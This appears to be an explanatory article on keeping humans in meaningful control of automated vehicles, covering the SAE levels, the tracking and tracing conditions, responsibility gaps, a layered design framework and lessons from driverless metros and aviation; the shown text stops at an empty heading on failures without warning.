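# Guidelines for keeping humans in control of automated vehicles

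## What it means for people to control an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, perform some or all of the driving. Driving automation ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. People are still held responsible for what these vehicles do. After a crash, the driver may face prosecution, the manufacturer may face a lawsuit, and the government may have to explain why it allowed the vehicle on the road. Researchers and regulators have therefore proposed guidelines meant to ensure that the people responsible for a vehicle can also influence it. The guidelines cover vehicle design, the training of drivers and remote operators, how public and private bodies run their roads, and the law.

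In an ordinary car, one person steers and brakes, and the law holds that person responsible. When software steers, the legally responsible person may have no practical way to change what happens next. Most of the guidelines are based on this problem.

### The SAE levels

Engineers and lawmakers usually use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, to describe how driving is divided between the person and the vehicle. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first published in 2014, defines the scale's six levels.

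| Level | SAE's name | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive. Warnings or emergency braking may help for a moment. |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive, while the system handles either steering or speed. |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Watch the road constantly and correct the system, which handles both steering and speed. |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Stay ready to resume driving on request. There is no need to watch the road in the meantime. |
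| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, while the system is engaged and within its design conditions. |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, in any road conditions that a human driver could manage. |

The important break lies between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 a human is driving, with support. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and the person may do something else. The label "Level 2-Plus" blurs that line, and in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) one of the people behind the standard rejected it outright. If a system drives by itself except when it makes a mistake, so that somebody has to keep paying attention, it does not count as an automated driving system in SAE's sense. (Writers on human control often use the term more loosely and include Level 2.)

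A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and at Level 1 in town. It also describes the role that the design assigns to each party, whatever they actually do. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The scale therefore shows who is supposed to be watching, but not whether anyone is watching or could do anything useful if they were.

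A system below Level 5 is designed to work only within its operational design domain, a set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, such as divided motorways in dry weather at moderate speed. When a Level 3 car nears the edge of that domain, or when a component fails, the system issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. If nobody takes over, the vehicle may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, moving by itself to a safer state, perhaps by slowing to a stop on the hard shoulder. Level 3 systems still rely on the driver as the fallback, whereas Level 4 and 5 systems must handle these situations without one. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary of the scale by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, a passenger at the highest level does not have to decide whether or how the vehicle should reach the safer state.

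What counts as "safer" depends on the circumstances. Stopping in a live traffic lane may be the best that a car with failed steering can do, but a poor choice for a car whose only trouble is heavy rain. The SAE definition lets the outcome vary with the failure, the domain and current conditions, which makes it hard to say when a vehicle has fallen short. Under a proposal from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), SAE would define an "attainable" minimal risk condition, the state that a vehicle can reach given its constraints, separately from an "expected" one.

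### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

Suppose a driver is travelling at 100 km/h in a Level 2 car with both hands on the wheel. The system has steered without trouble for forty minutes, and the driver's mind has wandered. A lorry crosses the road ahead and the system does not brake. The brakes work, and the driver is sober, awake and legally in charge. But the driver can avoid a crash only by noticing the lorry, realising that the car is not going to stop, and acting within the second or two that remain.

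*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a 2016 crash in which a driver died because the car's system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky.

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, use the term operational control for the ability to work a vehicle's controls. They argue that accident analyses show drivers in emergencies have sometimes nominally had this ability but been unable to use it, even though the manufacturer and the law expected them to. They cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26. A rule that holds the driver responsible for that whole distance may assign blame that the driver has no means of avoiding.

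Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why a person can be present without being in control. The person may be able to influence parts of a process, but not the parts that matter most. They may also lack the information or psychological capacity to respond well, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Some kinds of legal liability require little more than a causal link, but criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Where those are missing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, holding the nearest human responsible may be unfair and may also fail in court.

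### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In March 2013 the British government told parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with harm from weapons, contrasted that promise with Ministry of Defence doctrine in *Killer Robots* (2013). Under that doctrine, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out very little. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, an operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who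 assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the result.

Two years later, scientists and entrepreneurs including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk called in an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Calvert and colleagues trace the term to this letter, although Article 36 had used it earlier. As the phrase spread, it became less clear what people were meant to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that Article 36 had meant control over individual attacks, while others could take the words to cover whole weapon systems or only their critical functions. The same confusion can arise with cars, since a person might control the steering, the route, or the conditions under which the car may drive.

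Critics in the weapons debate also identified problems that largely apply to the driver of a Level 2 car. Militaries had commonly asked only that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this too loose because operators have incomplete information and very little time, the way a system presents information can bias them, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes.

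*Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, an early attempt to apply the idea to driving, stayed close to the military list. In it, control consists of making informed and conscious decisions, knowing enough about whether an action is lawful in its context, and having proper training. The paper raises the concern that automation requires people who can supervise a car, while licensing has produced people who can handle one. The list is sensible for a driver, but it is less useful once the driver becomes a passenger, and it leaves out the engineers and officials who decided how the car would behave.

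### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply the theory that policy-makers and designers lacked. They started from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that for a person to be morally responsible for an ordinary action, the process leading to it must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a stranger in need outside but cannot leave the house fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both tests accordingly.

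The reworked test of responding to reasons is the tracking condition. A system meets it when its behaviour is demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. For a car and a pedestrian, that comes to a pair of conditionals:

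- If a pedestrian were in the road, the system would register a pedestrian.
- If no pedestrian were in the road, the system would not register one.

Both have to hold across a wide range of situations, and good test results don't prove that they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. A car that recognised pedestrians only at marked crossings would have the same defect, and tests held only at marked crossings would not reveal it.

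To meet the condition, the car must both register the pedestrian and act as the relevant people have reason to want, which here means braking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the system to comply with all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not with one driver's eccentric reading of them. They add that better sensors are only one way to achieve this. If a vehicle cannot deal safely with cyclists, a road authority can give the vehicle a separate lane, and the combination of vehicle and road may then meet the condition. In this theory, the "system" always includes the people, the roads and the rules as well as the machine.

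The tracing condition is the reworked test of ownership. Philosophers have long used tracing to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash that he was in no state to prevent. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person to everyone who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

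The condition requires the same person to understand the car's limits and accept responsibility for it. Suppose a carmaker's engineers know that the sensors perform badly in low sun, but assume that any crash will be the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts that responsibility but believes that the car can see perfectly well. The car fails the condition, however clear the user agreement is, because neither the engineers nor the driver meet both requirements. The company cannot fix this by naming someone as responsible after a crash, because the condition is meant to ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore call for new driver training and licensing, and for research into whether drivers can in practice do what the design requires of them.

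A vehicle can meet both conditions and still serve bad aims. Its owners are then clearly in control and to blame.

### Proximal and distal reasons

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, and several people usually have reasons that bear on the same movement of a car. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, order these reasons by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. They had begun developing this ordering for cars that a person can either drive or leave to the system.

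The intention to brake or turn the wheel now is at the proximal end of the scale. The intention to take the next exit and the plan to get home safely are slightly more distal. All of these typically belong to the driver. The designer's reasons are more distal, expressed in a decision made years earlier about how large a gap the car should keep. The regulator's reasons, expressed in traffic law and approval rules, are more distal still, and society's general norms, such as the wish that nobody should get hurt, are at the distal end. A driver who brakes therefore exercises proximal control, while a ministry that sets a speed limit exercises distal control.

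Reasons at different distances can conflict. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football match and does not mind going slightly over the speed limit, but would not want the car to take sharp turns at high speed. A car that tracks the right reasons will get the passenger home, slow down for the turns, and still keep to the limit.

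A car can therefore respond to every touch of the pedals and still be under poor control. The car in the 2016 crash presumably would have slowed if its driver had braked, but it failed to serve the driver's more distal wish to arrive alive. The least intuitive part of the theory is that adding automation can increase human control, provided the automation serves such distal reasons better than an inattentive driver would.

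The scale also widens the search for people who should answer for a crash. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber, running in automated mode with a human operator on board, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been in a position to brake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it too simple to blame only the operator. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had made the tests possible because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both aims contributed to the car's behaviour, so they think some of the moral blame falls, at first sight, on the company and the state as well. The scale ranks reasons by distance but does not measure how much blame each party bears, and which reasons ought to prevail remains a moral and political question.

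### Four responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when harm occurs and nobody can fairly answer for it, or when nobody was in place to prevent it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers can no longer predict what the machines will do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that learning is only one of several causes, since large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before computers did. They also argue that the term groups together four different problems.

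A culpability gap exists when no one can fairly be blamed. A crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, the firms that supplied the software and the data, and the agency that licensed the driver. Each may have a legitimate excuse, because none of them alone could have foreseen or prevented it.

People ordinarily owe one another an explanation for what they do, and the moral accountability gap arises when they cannot give one. If a car swerves and hits someone, and neither its driver nor its engineers can work out why it swerved, they cannot give that person an explanation.

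Officials have a stricter version of the same duty, because they must explain their decisions to a forum such as a parliament or a court. A public accountability gap appears when they cannot, typically because the decision depends on software that a private contractor wrote and will not disclose. A road authority that used such software to direct automated traffic would risk creating this gap.

The active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong. The people who design, manage or use a vehicle may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may know it but lack the skill or motivation to do it. Examples include engineers who consider only the technical benefits of a feature and drivers who have never learned to supervise an automated system.

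Keeping the four apart matters because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. A compensation scheme that pays victims without proof of fault does nothing to make engineers more careful. Software that can explain its decisions may help an investigator months later without helping the driver at the time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that blame does not always require explainable software, since a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour is culpable for that decision. They present tracing as a guard against two kinds of injustice: scapegoating the driver and holding nobody responsible for an avoidable crash.

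Some philosophers disagree and consider certain responsibility gaps acceptable in exchange for safer machines. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a more basic objection, arguing that the concept as the literature defines it is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Whether engineers can use the concept

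The main doubt about meaningful human control is that it is too abstract to guide design. Tracking and tracing are more definite than the slogan they replaced, but they leave much open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that someone must set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system responds to the world, but they do not set one. Kozlovski asks what it takes to understand a system's capabilities. It could mean knowing how a car typically behaves or, by a far higher standard, having expert knowledge of its inner logic. The theory deliberately leaves this choice open so that it can fit different settings.

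Kozlovski also argues that reasons, even after they are weighed against each other, may not favour a single course of action. For example, waiting behind a cyclist and overtaking with a wide margin may both be defensible. A designer instructed to follow the balance of reasons then cannot determine which action to program, and more detail would not remove this difficulty.

The reply is that the two conditions were never meant as a specification. Calvert and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a control philosophy, which prescribes what the relation between people and vehicle must be like. Design methods must then make this specific to a particular vehicle and road, and researchers have since proposed frameworks for doing so and ways of measuring the result. This seems right, since traffic law also requires drivers to take due care, and courts and examiners work out what that means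 in fog. But the reply leaves all the detail to the methods. Until one of them specifies how many seconds a driver gets to take over, and who at the manufacturer is responsible for the limits of the sensors, a company could claim meaningful human control for almost any car with a steering wheel.

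## A design framework covering vehicle, road and government

Calvert and colleagues developed a framework of two diagrams for applying tracking and tracing to road traffic. The integrated system proximity framework shows whose reasons should guide a vehicle and which people and devices act on those reasons. The operational process design diagram shows how this arrangement changes over time, especially after something goes wrong.

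### Three layers

Calvert and colleagues keep Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's ordering of reasons, from distal to proximal, for the human layer, and add one layer for vehicles and another for infrastructure. Each layer has a row of reasons and a row of "system control components", which are whatever acts on those reasons. These components are people in the human layer and mostly machines in the others.

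| Layer | Reasons | Control components |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Values and norms; plans; intentions | Society; designers and policymakers; law enforcement; drivers and passengers |
| Vehicles | Operational design domain and legislation; programmed limits; the goals that the software optimises | Wireless links to other vehicles and the roadside; automated driving system; driver assistance features and the driver's display |
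| Infrastructure | Road design, physical condition and rated readiness for automation; limits and goals of traffic control systems | Traffic management centre and its messages to vehicles; traffic signals, signs and road markings |

The reasons in the lower two layers are ones that people have built into cars and roads. In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for practitioners, Calvert, Johnsen and George give the example of a car model whose sensors work poorly in low light. A manufacturer that does not want to hurt anyone can limit the car's operational design domain to daylight, and lawmakers can ban the use of the system outside that domain. Engineers can also act closer to the moment of driving by lowering the car's top speed or making it keep a longer gap.

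The lines of tracking connect human reasons to control components. For each component, a designer or regulator asks whether its behaviour follows the reasons that apply to it. The lines of tracing run from the people in the top layer to the vehicles and roads they oversee. For these lines, the designer or regulator asks who understands the component and answers for it. The white paper uses dotted lines for tracking in the infrastructure layer because the connection there is often less direct. For example, a worn lane marking affects how a car steers, though nobody intended it to.

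### A car stuck behind double-parked vehicles

The white paper illustrates the infrastructure layer with an automated vehicle whose lane is blocked by double-parked cars. The vehicle can pass them only by crossing a solid centre line, which its safety settings prevent it from doing on its own. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the traffic management centre, the control room from which a road operator manages its network, could permit the vehicle to cross in that one situation, with due regard for safety.

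Whether this works also depends on the other two layers. In the human layer, the passenger and the drivers queuing behind want to get moving. Legislators want vehicles to stay on their own side of the line to avoid oncoming traffic. That purpose still matters here, but it hardly requires a car to wait indefinitely behind a delivery van. A car that never crossed the line would obey the marking without serving the reasons behind it, whereas a human driver would wait for a gap and edge past.

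In the vehicle layer, the ban on crossing is programmed, so the designers must have built in an exception that somebody outside the car can trigger. They must also have decided how the car behaves once it has permission, perhaps moving at walking pace and stopping if anything approaches. If the parked cars hide the opposite lane from the sensors, the infrastructure has to supply what the car needs to cross safely, such as a camera view of the street and a reliable data link. The centre's staff also need the legal authority to waive the marking.

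Tracing is the harder condition to meet. The person in the control room may know the street but not how far the car's sensors can detect past an obstruction, while the designers know the sensors but have never seen the street. If the car hits a cyclist while it is on the wrong side of the road, each may have assumed the other had checked. At least one of them needs to both understand the car's limits and accept responsibility for the crossing. The manufacturer could train the centre's staff, or restrict the exception to places where the car can detect far enough ahead by itself. If the same street is blocked every day, adding a loading bay may be the best remedy.

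### How the system changes after an incident

The process diagram centres on a connected automated vehicle that either the driver or the automated driving system can control. Around the vehicle, the diagram shows its designers (anyone who designs any part of it), government and regulators, society, and the surrounding traffic and roads. An outside controller, such as a traffic management centre, may also intervene.

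Society's values influence regulation, and both influence what designers build into the vehicle. What happens on the road then influences the designers in two ways. They may notice a problem and correct it themselves, or the public may react to an incident and put pressure on the government, which then puts pressure on the manufacturer. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla both had software that let drivers use in-car entertainment on the move. Mercedes-Benz corrected the problem itself, while Tesla changed its software after pressure from the regulator. Calvert and colleagues think regulators have generally reacted more slowly than the industry, and have often been either very restrictive or too permissive.

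In the framework, explicit distal updating is a deliberate correction by somebody at a distance from the driving, who changes the vehicle, the rules or what the driver knows. Examples include redesigns, software updates, new regulations and training courses. Implicit proximal updating is what a driver or an automated driving system learns from experience on the road. A driver who nearly runs into a braking car may keep a longer gap from then on, and a system that can learn might do the same.

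Other combinations exist, but designers cannot rely on them. A driver who switches on a speed limiter makes an explicit proximal change, which lasts only a short time. If a road authority alters a road for unrelated reasons and happens to improve human control, that is an implicit distal update.

The distinction matters for responsibility because an investigator can ask whoever approved a deliberate update why they did so, but nobody approves what a driver learns from experience, which may be wrong. Drivers learn caution from near misses, but most trips in a good Level 2 car pass without one, and a driver may conclude from those trips that there is no need to watch the road. Calvert and colleagues choose examples in which experience improves control, so they give little idea of how often it weakens it.

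It is also unclear where the automated driving system belongs. The layered framework treats it as a fairly distal component, because designers program almost all of it in advance, but the process diagram shows it as a proximal agent alongside the driver. Calvert and colleagues accept that people may dispute where components sit on the scale, but do not think the placement matters much. That seems right for a traffic light, but the placement of software that learns affects who is expected to answer for a change in the car's behaviour.

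### Vehicles that learn

When Calvert and colleagues wrote their chapter in 2022–23, developers already used machine learning extensively to detect objects, but the group considered full control of a car's motion by a self-learning system "still very far off". The technology has since advanced. In early 2024 Tesla began sending customers driver-assistance software in which a neural network trained on video clips of driving replaced much of the hand-written code for city streets.

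Their main concern applies to the newer systems too. Engineers train a network towards a measurable target, such as labelling objects correctly, which is only a substitute for what people want the car to do. The chapter mentions automated vehicles that misread a crossing truck or an approaching tunnel. Calvert and colleagues think the software probably labelled its distorted input as well as its training allowed. The vehicles still did not respond to what was in front of them, so they failed the tracking condition.

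They recommend building human reasons into the training targets and ensuring that those reasons carry through from perception to steering. They also want a built-in check against a basic set of human reasons. In a car with separate software for seeing, planning and steering, engineers can put this check between the stages. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has fewer places for one, so the check might have to be a separate program that blocks dangerous commands. If engineers rely on training examples alone, the car learns from whichever drivers the company selected and may pick up their bad habits.

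How a car learns also affects tracing. If a network learns at the company and reaches customers as a software release, the change is an explicit distal update, even though the network learns from experience on the road. The company can test the release before deciding whether to send it out, but the people who approve it still need to understand how the car's behaviour has changed, which is harder than reading a rewritten rule. Tracing would be harder still for a car that kept learning after its sale, because two cars of the same model could come to drive differently without anyone having decided that they should.

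### The safety buffer

However engineers build an automated driving system, its behaviour will not match human reasons perfectly. Calvert and colleagues therefore advise designers to add a margin, which they write as *b*:

Reasons(system) → Reasons(human) + *b*

The left side represents the reasons that designers have embedded in the automated driving system. The arrow means that these should come as close as possible to human reasons, and *b* is a safety buffer for any remaining mismatch. The expression is a design aim. Nobody can use it to calculate a value, because reasons have no unit and the chapter gives no method for sizing the buffer.

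One example of a buffer is extra time to hand over control. Suppose designers expect drivers to need eight seconds to resume driving. If the car issues its takeover request twelve seconds before it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the extra four seconds are the buffer. Another is a confirmation request, in which the car asks whether the driver or passenger is sure before it goes ahead.

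A larger safety margin does not always make a vehicle safer. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues describe trials in Norway in which small automated shuttle buses stopped abruptly when cyclists passed close by. The trials' risk assessments listed falls during abrupt stops among the main dangers to passengers. Other road users may also misjudge a cautious vehicle. Of the 21 accidents reported for Waymo's cars in 2017, 19 were rear-end collisions at junctions with traffic lights. Hoem and colleagues blame human drivers who misread what the cars would do, for instance by not expecting them to stop at a yellow light. Waymo later patented software that lets its cars drive through yellow lights.

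A confirmation request also uses up time that the driver may not have. Designers therefore have to decide whom a buffer protects and who bears the risk it creates.

### Lessons from aircraft and ships

Calvert and colleagues based the framework partly on the record of other automated transport. Their main example of success is airliners. The industry worked with users to automate flying gradually, while systematic incident reporting, training and control centres supported the crews.

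The Boeing 737 Max was an exception. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert and colleagues attribute the crashes to faulty sensors linked to a new automatic control system, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know the system existed. The pilots were nominally in control but had no opportunity to understand what the aircraft could do, so they could not meet the tracing condition.

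Unmanned aircraft developed outside the regular aviation industry, and their safety record is much worse than that of crewed aircraft. Hoem and colleagues cite American figures from 2013 showing that large drones had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one for crewed aircraft. Poorly designed displays and controls on the ground were among the leading causes. The figures are old, but they illustrate a problem that moving the operator out of the vehicle can create.

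Supervising an automated system for long periods can be risky, as experience on ships shows. Many vessels use dynamic positioning, which holds a ship in place automatically. Operators told researchers that the work was "99% boredom and 1% panic". The panic came when something went wrong, because many alarms sounded at once and it was hard to get an overview. Calvert and colleagues conclude that a person returning to a task needs to grasp the system's state at a glance.

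They also cite a review of 100 shipping accidents by Wróbel and colleagues, who asked what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous. Groundings would probably have been less common, but groundings and fires would probably have had worse consequences because nobody would have been on board to deal with them. The same trade-off arises when a company removes the driver from a taxi, so there is reason to plan the emergency response beforehand.

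Developers do not always plan in that order. In Norway, a small-scale version of a driverless passenger ferry lost its positioning system during early tests and ran into the harbour. Hoem and colleagues report that at the start of 2021 the project still had no established plan for who would operate the ferry or intervene in an emergency. They found that developers in other projects also automated as much as possible and assumed that people could monitor the rest.

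### How far a metro resembles a road

Metros have run without drivers since the early 1980s. In *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), the international association of public transport (UITP) reports that 60 cities had 2,279 km of fully automated lines at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. Calvert and colleagues attribute the safety of these lines largely to separation. Other traffic and people cannot get onto the tracks, doors close off the platform edge, and control rooms monitor the lines continuously.

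The chapter also says that no known major accidents, injuries or deaths on automated rail or metro systems had a failure of the automation as their primary cause. This is wrong. On 1 June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at the end of the track. It had reached 25 km/h. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), the crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. (The line is a rubber-tyred guideway, a close relative of the metro.)

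The cause was a broken cable. It carried the command that set the motors' direction, and it had rubbed against a steel part until its insulation wore through. Without a command, the motor controller used the last direction in its memory. The equipment that cleared the train to depart read a different circuit, on which the direction appeared correct. No device checked whether the train was moving backwards, and the dispatchers saw no alarm before it left.

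*Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) traces the fault to a motor control system that followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. A driver would probably have noticed that the train was going the wrong way and braked. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the railway company, the vehicle maker and the equipment maker had not adequately compared their understanding of the design. None of them seems to have realised what drivers had contributed on the earlier trains. Carmakers could repeat the mistake if they reuse parts from driver-assistance systems in driverless vehicles.

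In Kuala Lumpur in May 2021, an automated train carrying 213 passengers hit an empty train that had been returned to human control, injuring more than 200 people, the Associated Press (2021) reported. The preliminary investigation blamed the empty train's driver, who was going the wrong way.

Bernama's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* (2021) reports later findings that spread the responsibility more widely. Both of the empty train's onboard communication units had failed, so the control centre could no longer control it and ordered a staff member to drive it to the next station. The driver and the controller ignored critical procedures. The passenger train then left its station before anyone had accurately confirmed that the empty train was back in automatic mode.

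On that line, manually driven trains ran among automated ones only in rare emergencies. On most roads, automated vehicles will constantly share the space with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, so they will not have the main reason for the metro's good record, a track closed to everyone else.

A city can partly imitate it with dedicated lanes or slow vehicles on fixed routes, but people are still needed. Hoem and colleagues describe a Norwegian hospital where 21 automated carts follow set paths at about 2 km/h. The carts have 100 to 130 minor incidents a year, and the hospital always keeps an operator in the control room. Singapore started running driverless trains in 2003, but by 2018 most had staff on board again because someone on the train could deal with breakdowns faster.

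The organisational lessons from driverless metros apply to road vehicles better than the engineering does. Road authorities can limit where automated vehicles operate, companies can have people ready to intervene, and both can record small failures before they become serious. The metro industry has kept weak records itself. Hoem and colleagues found no accident figures for driverless trains that took account of distance travelled, so part of the trains' reputation for safety is not supported by data.

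### An exercise for finding gaps

In the white paper, Calvert and colleagues propose that organisations use the two diagrams together in a "substitution exercise", replacing the general terms with real laws, organisations and systems. They want governments and regulators to lead the exercise, in consultation with carmakers, drivers' organisations and other groups.

1. The participants list the human reasons that matter most, now and perhaps one, two or five years ahead. They check which of these appear in policy documents, and name the people and organisations that can act on them.
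2. They do the same for vehicles and infrastructure, listing the operational design domains, laws, driving systems and roadside services that exist.
3. They draw the lines of tracking and tracing, asking whether each human reason has a place in the lower layers and who supervises what.
4. They use the process diagram to define roles and responsibilities more sharply, then test the result with what-if scenarios. If a particular thing goes wrong, who is morally responsible, and how could someone have reduced the risk?

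The exercise can reveal that people hold a reason nobody has stated, that a stated reason has not been put into law or an operational design domain, or that it is in the law but not yet in the software. In the double-parked cars example, a group might find that the traffic centre has the technical means to let a car cross the line but not the legal power. Calvert and colleagues suggest that authorities could then require companies to set out their approach to human control in an action plan.

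They admit that a theoretical exercise may not find every gap. Its results depend heavily on who takes part. A group of officials and executives could have filled in both diagrams for the Yokohama line without learning that the motor controller stored its last direction. Finding that fault would have required someone who knew the controller and someone else to ask what would happen if the cable broke. The exercise therefore supplements ordinary engineering analysis of failures but cannot replace it.

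### Nine principles and a workshop

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends the approach from cars to autonomous systems in general and bases it on nine principles.

| Principle | What it asks of the people responsible |
|---|---|
| Distal–proximal distinction | Identify those who influence the system from a distance as well as those close to its operation. |
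| Tracing | Make sure that at least one capable person understands the system and their own responsibility for it. |
| Tracking | Make the system behave in ways that people accept, and let them challenge its performance. |
| Integrated system perspective | Define how far the system extends, and include its parts and the interactions between them. |
| Evaluation and design | Apply meaningful human control when designing a system and when assessing one already in use. |
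| Distal and proximal updating | Use the results of evaluation to improve both the system and the people who control it. |
| Co-creation | Involve a broad range of affected and knowledgeable people in design and evaluation. |
| Joint human–machine control | Make clear what the person does and what the machine does, whether they act together or in turn. |
| Redundancy | Provide safeguards in case part of the system fails. |

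Several of these restate the original theory or the earlier framework. Redundancy is the main addition. Calvert took it from related work, noting that it was absent from the theory of meaningful human control. For a car, redundancy could mean a second braking system, or a minimal risk manoeuvre that works even if the driver does not respond.

Calvert compiled the list through conceptual synthesis, which means picking out the key ideas in a body of literature and fitting them together. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related concepts, and consulted six experts about which concepts to include. Calvert did not intend the review to be exhaustive, and expects those who adapt the framework to a particular field to validate it with regulators and industry.

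A synthesis like this can show that ideas from different fields are compatible, and it can reveal what has been left out, such as redundancy. It cannot show whether vehicles designed according to the principles are safer, or how well a given vehicle satisfies them. Researchers have proposed separate scoring methods for the latter. The overlap with the earlier framework is not independent support, because Calvert helped write both.

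A workshop at Delft University of Technology provided evidence from practice. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report the views of 11 invited experts from academia, applied research, industry and government. The experts identified eight issues:

- Drivers of Level 2 and 3 vehicles often lack meaningful control, and some do not know which mode their car is in.
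- Automated vehicles may cause new types of accident, which the public might not accept even if the total number falls.
- Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do, and manufacturers, regulators and drivers mistrust one another.
- Driving tests do not prepare people to supervise automation.
- Vehicles lack adequate backup for when a component or the driver fails.
- The division of responsibility between driver and system is ambiguous.
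- Regulations are vague, and regulators interpret them differently.
- Competition encourages companies to bring higher levels of automation to market before regulation is ready.

The participants proposed three actions. The first was to set up learning communities in which governments, manufacturers and researchers would share knowledge, preferably about one use at a time, such as trucking or public transport. The second was continuous assessment of drivers, and the third was safety certification that continues after a vehicle goes on sale. Certifiers would examine software updates as well as hardware, because an update can suddenly change how a car behaves. The participants acknowledged that this certification still needs substantial research, including on what counts as appropriate behaviour for an automated vehicle.

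The participants generally agreed on all these points but did not rank them. Agreement among 11 people selected by the organisers is weak evidence of how common or serious each problem is. The day began with a presentation on meaningful human control and its importance, so the participants' support for the concept is not surprising. Their account of practical difficulties is more useful, because people who regulate or build vehicles may see problems that do not appear in published research. Calvert and Zgonnikov present the results as a contribution to a continuing discussion. Neither the workshop nor the synthesis compared vehicles designed with and without the framework.

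## Handing over and sharing the steering

Researchers have studied the handover from the automated driving system to the driver in well over a hundred experiments, so designers have more data on it than on most aspects of human control. The results vary widely, and people sometimes apply them to situations the experiments did not cover.

### The steps of a handover

In a Level 3 car, a handover normally follows this sequence:

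1. The system detects that it is approaching a limit, such as the end of its operational design domain or an obstacle it cannot handle.
2. It issues a takeover request.
3. The driver notices the request and looks at the road.
4. The driver works out what is happening and decides what to do.
5. The driver takes hold of the controls and steers or brakes.
6. The driver brings the car back to a steady speed and position in its lane.

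*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides the driver's part in a takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. In practice these stages overlap. For example, a startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding why the car requested it.

Each step can fail. The sensors may miss the obstacle, so the car issues no takeover request. A driver looking at a phone may not see a symbol on the dashboard. Another may look up but believe the car is still steering, or understand the danger but lose a second putting the phone down. Drivers who respond in time may still swerve or brake too hard. In a Level 2 car, the first two steps may not happen, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

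### Failures without warning

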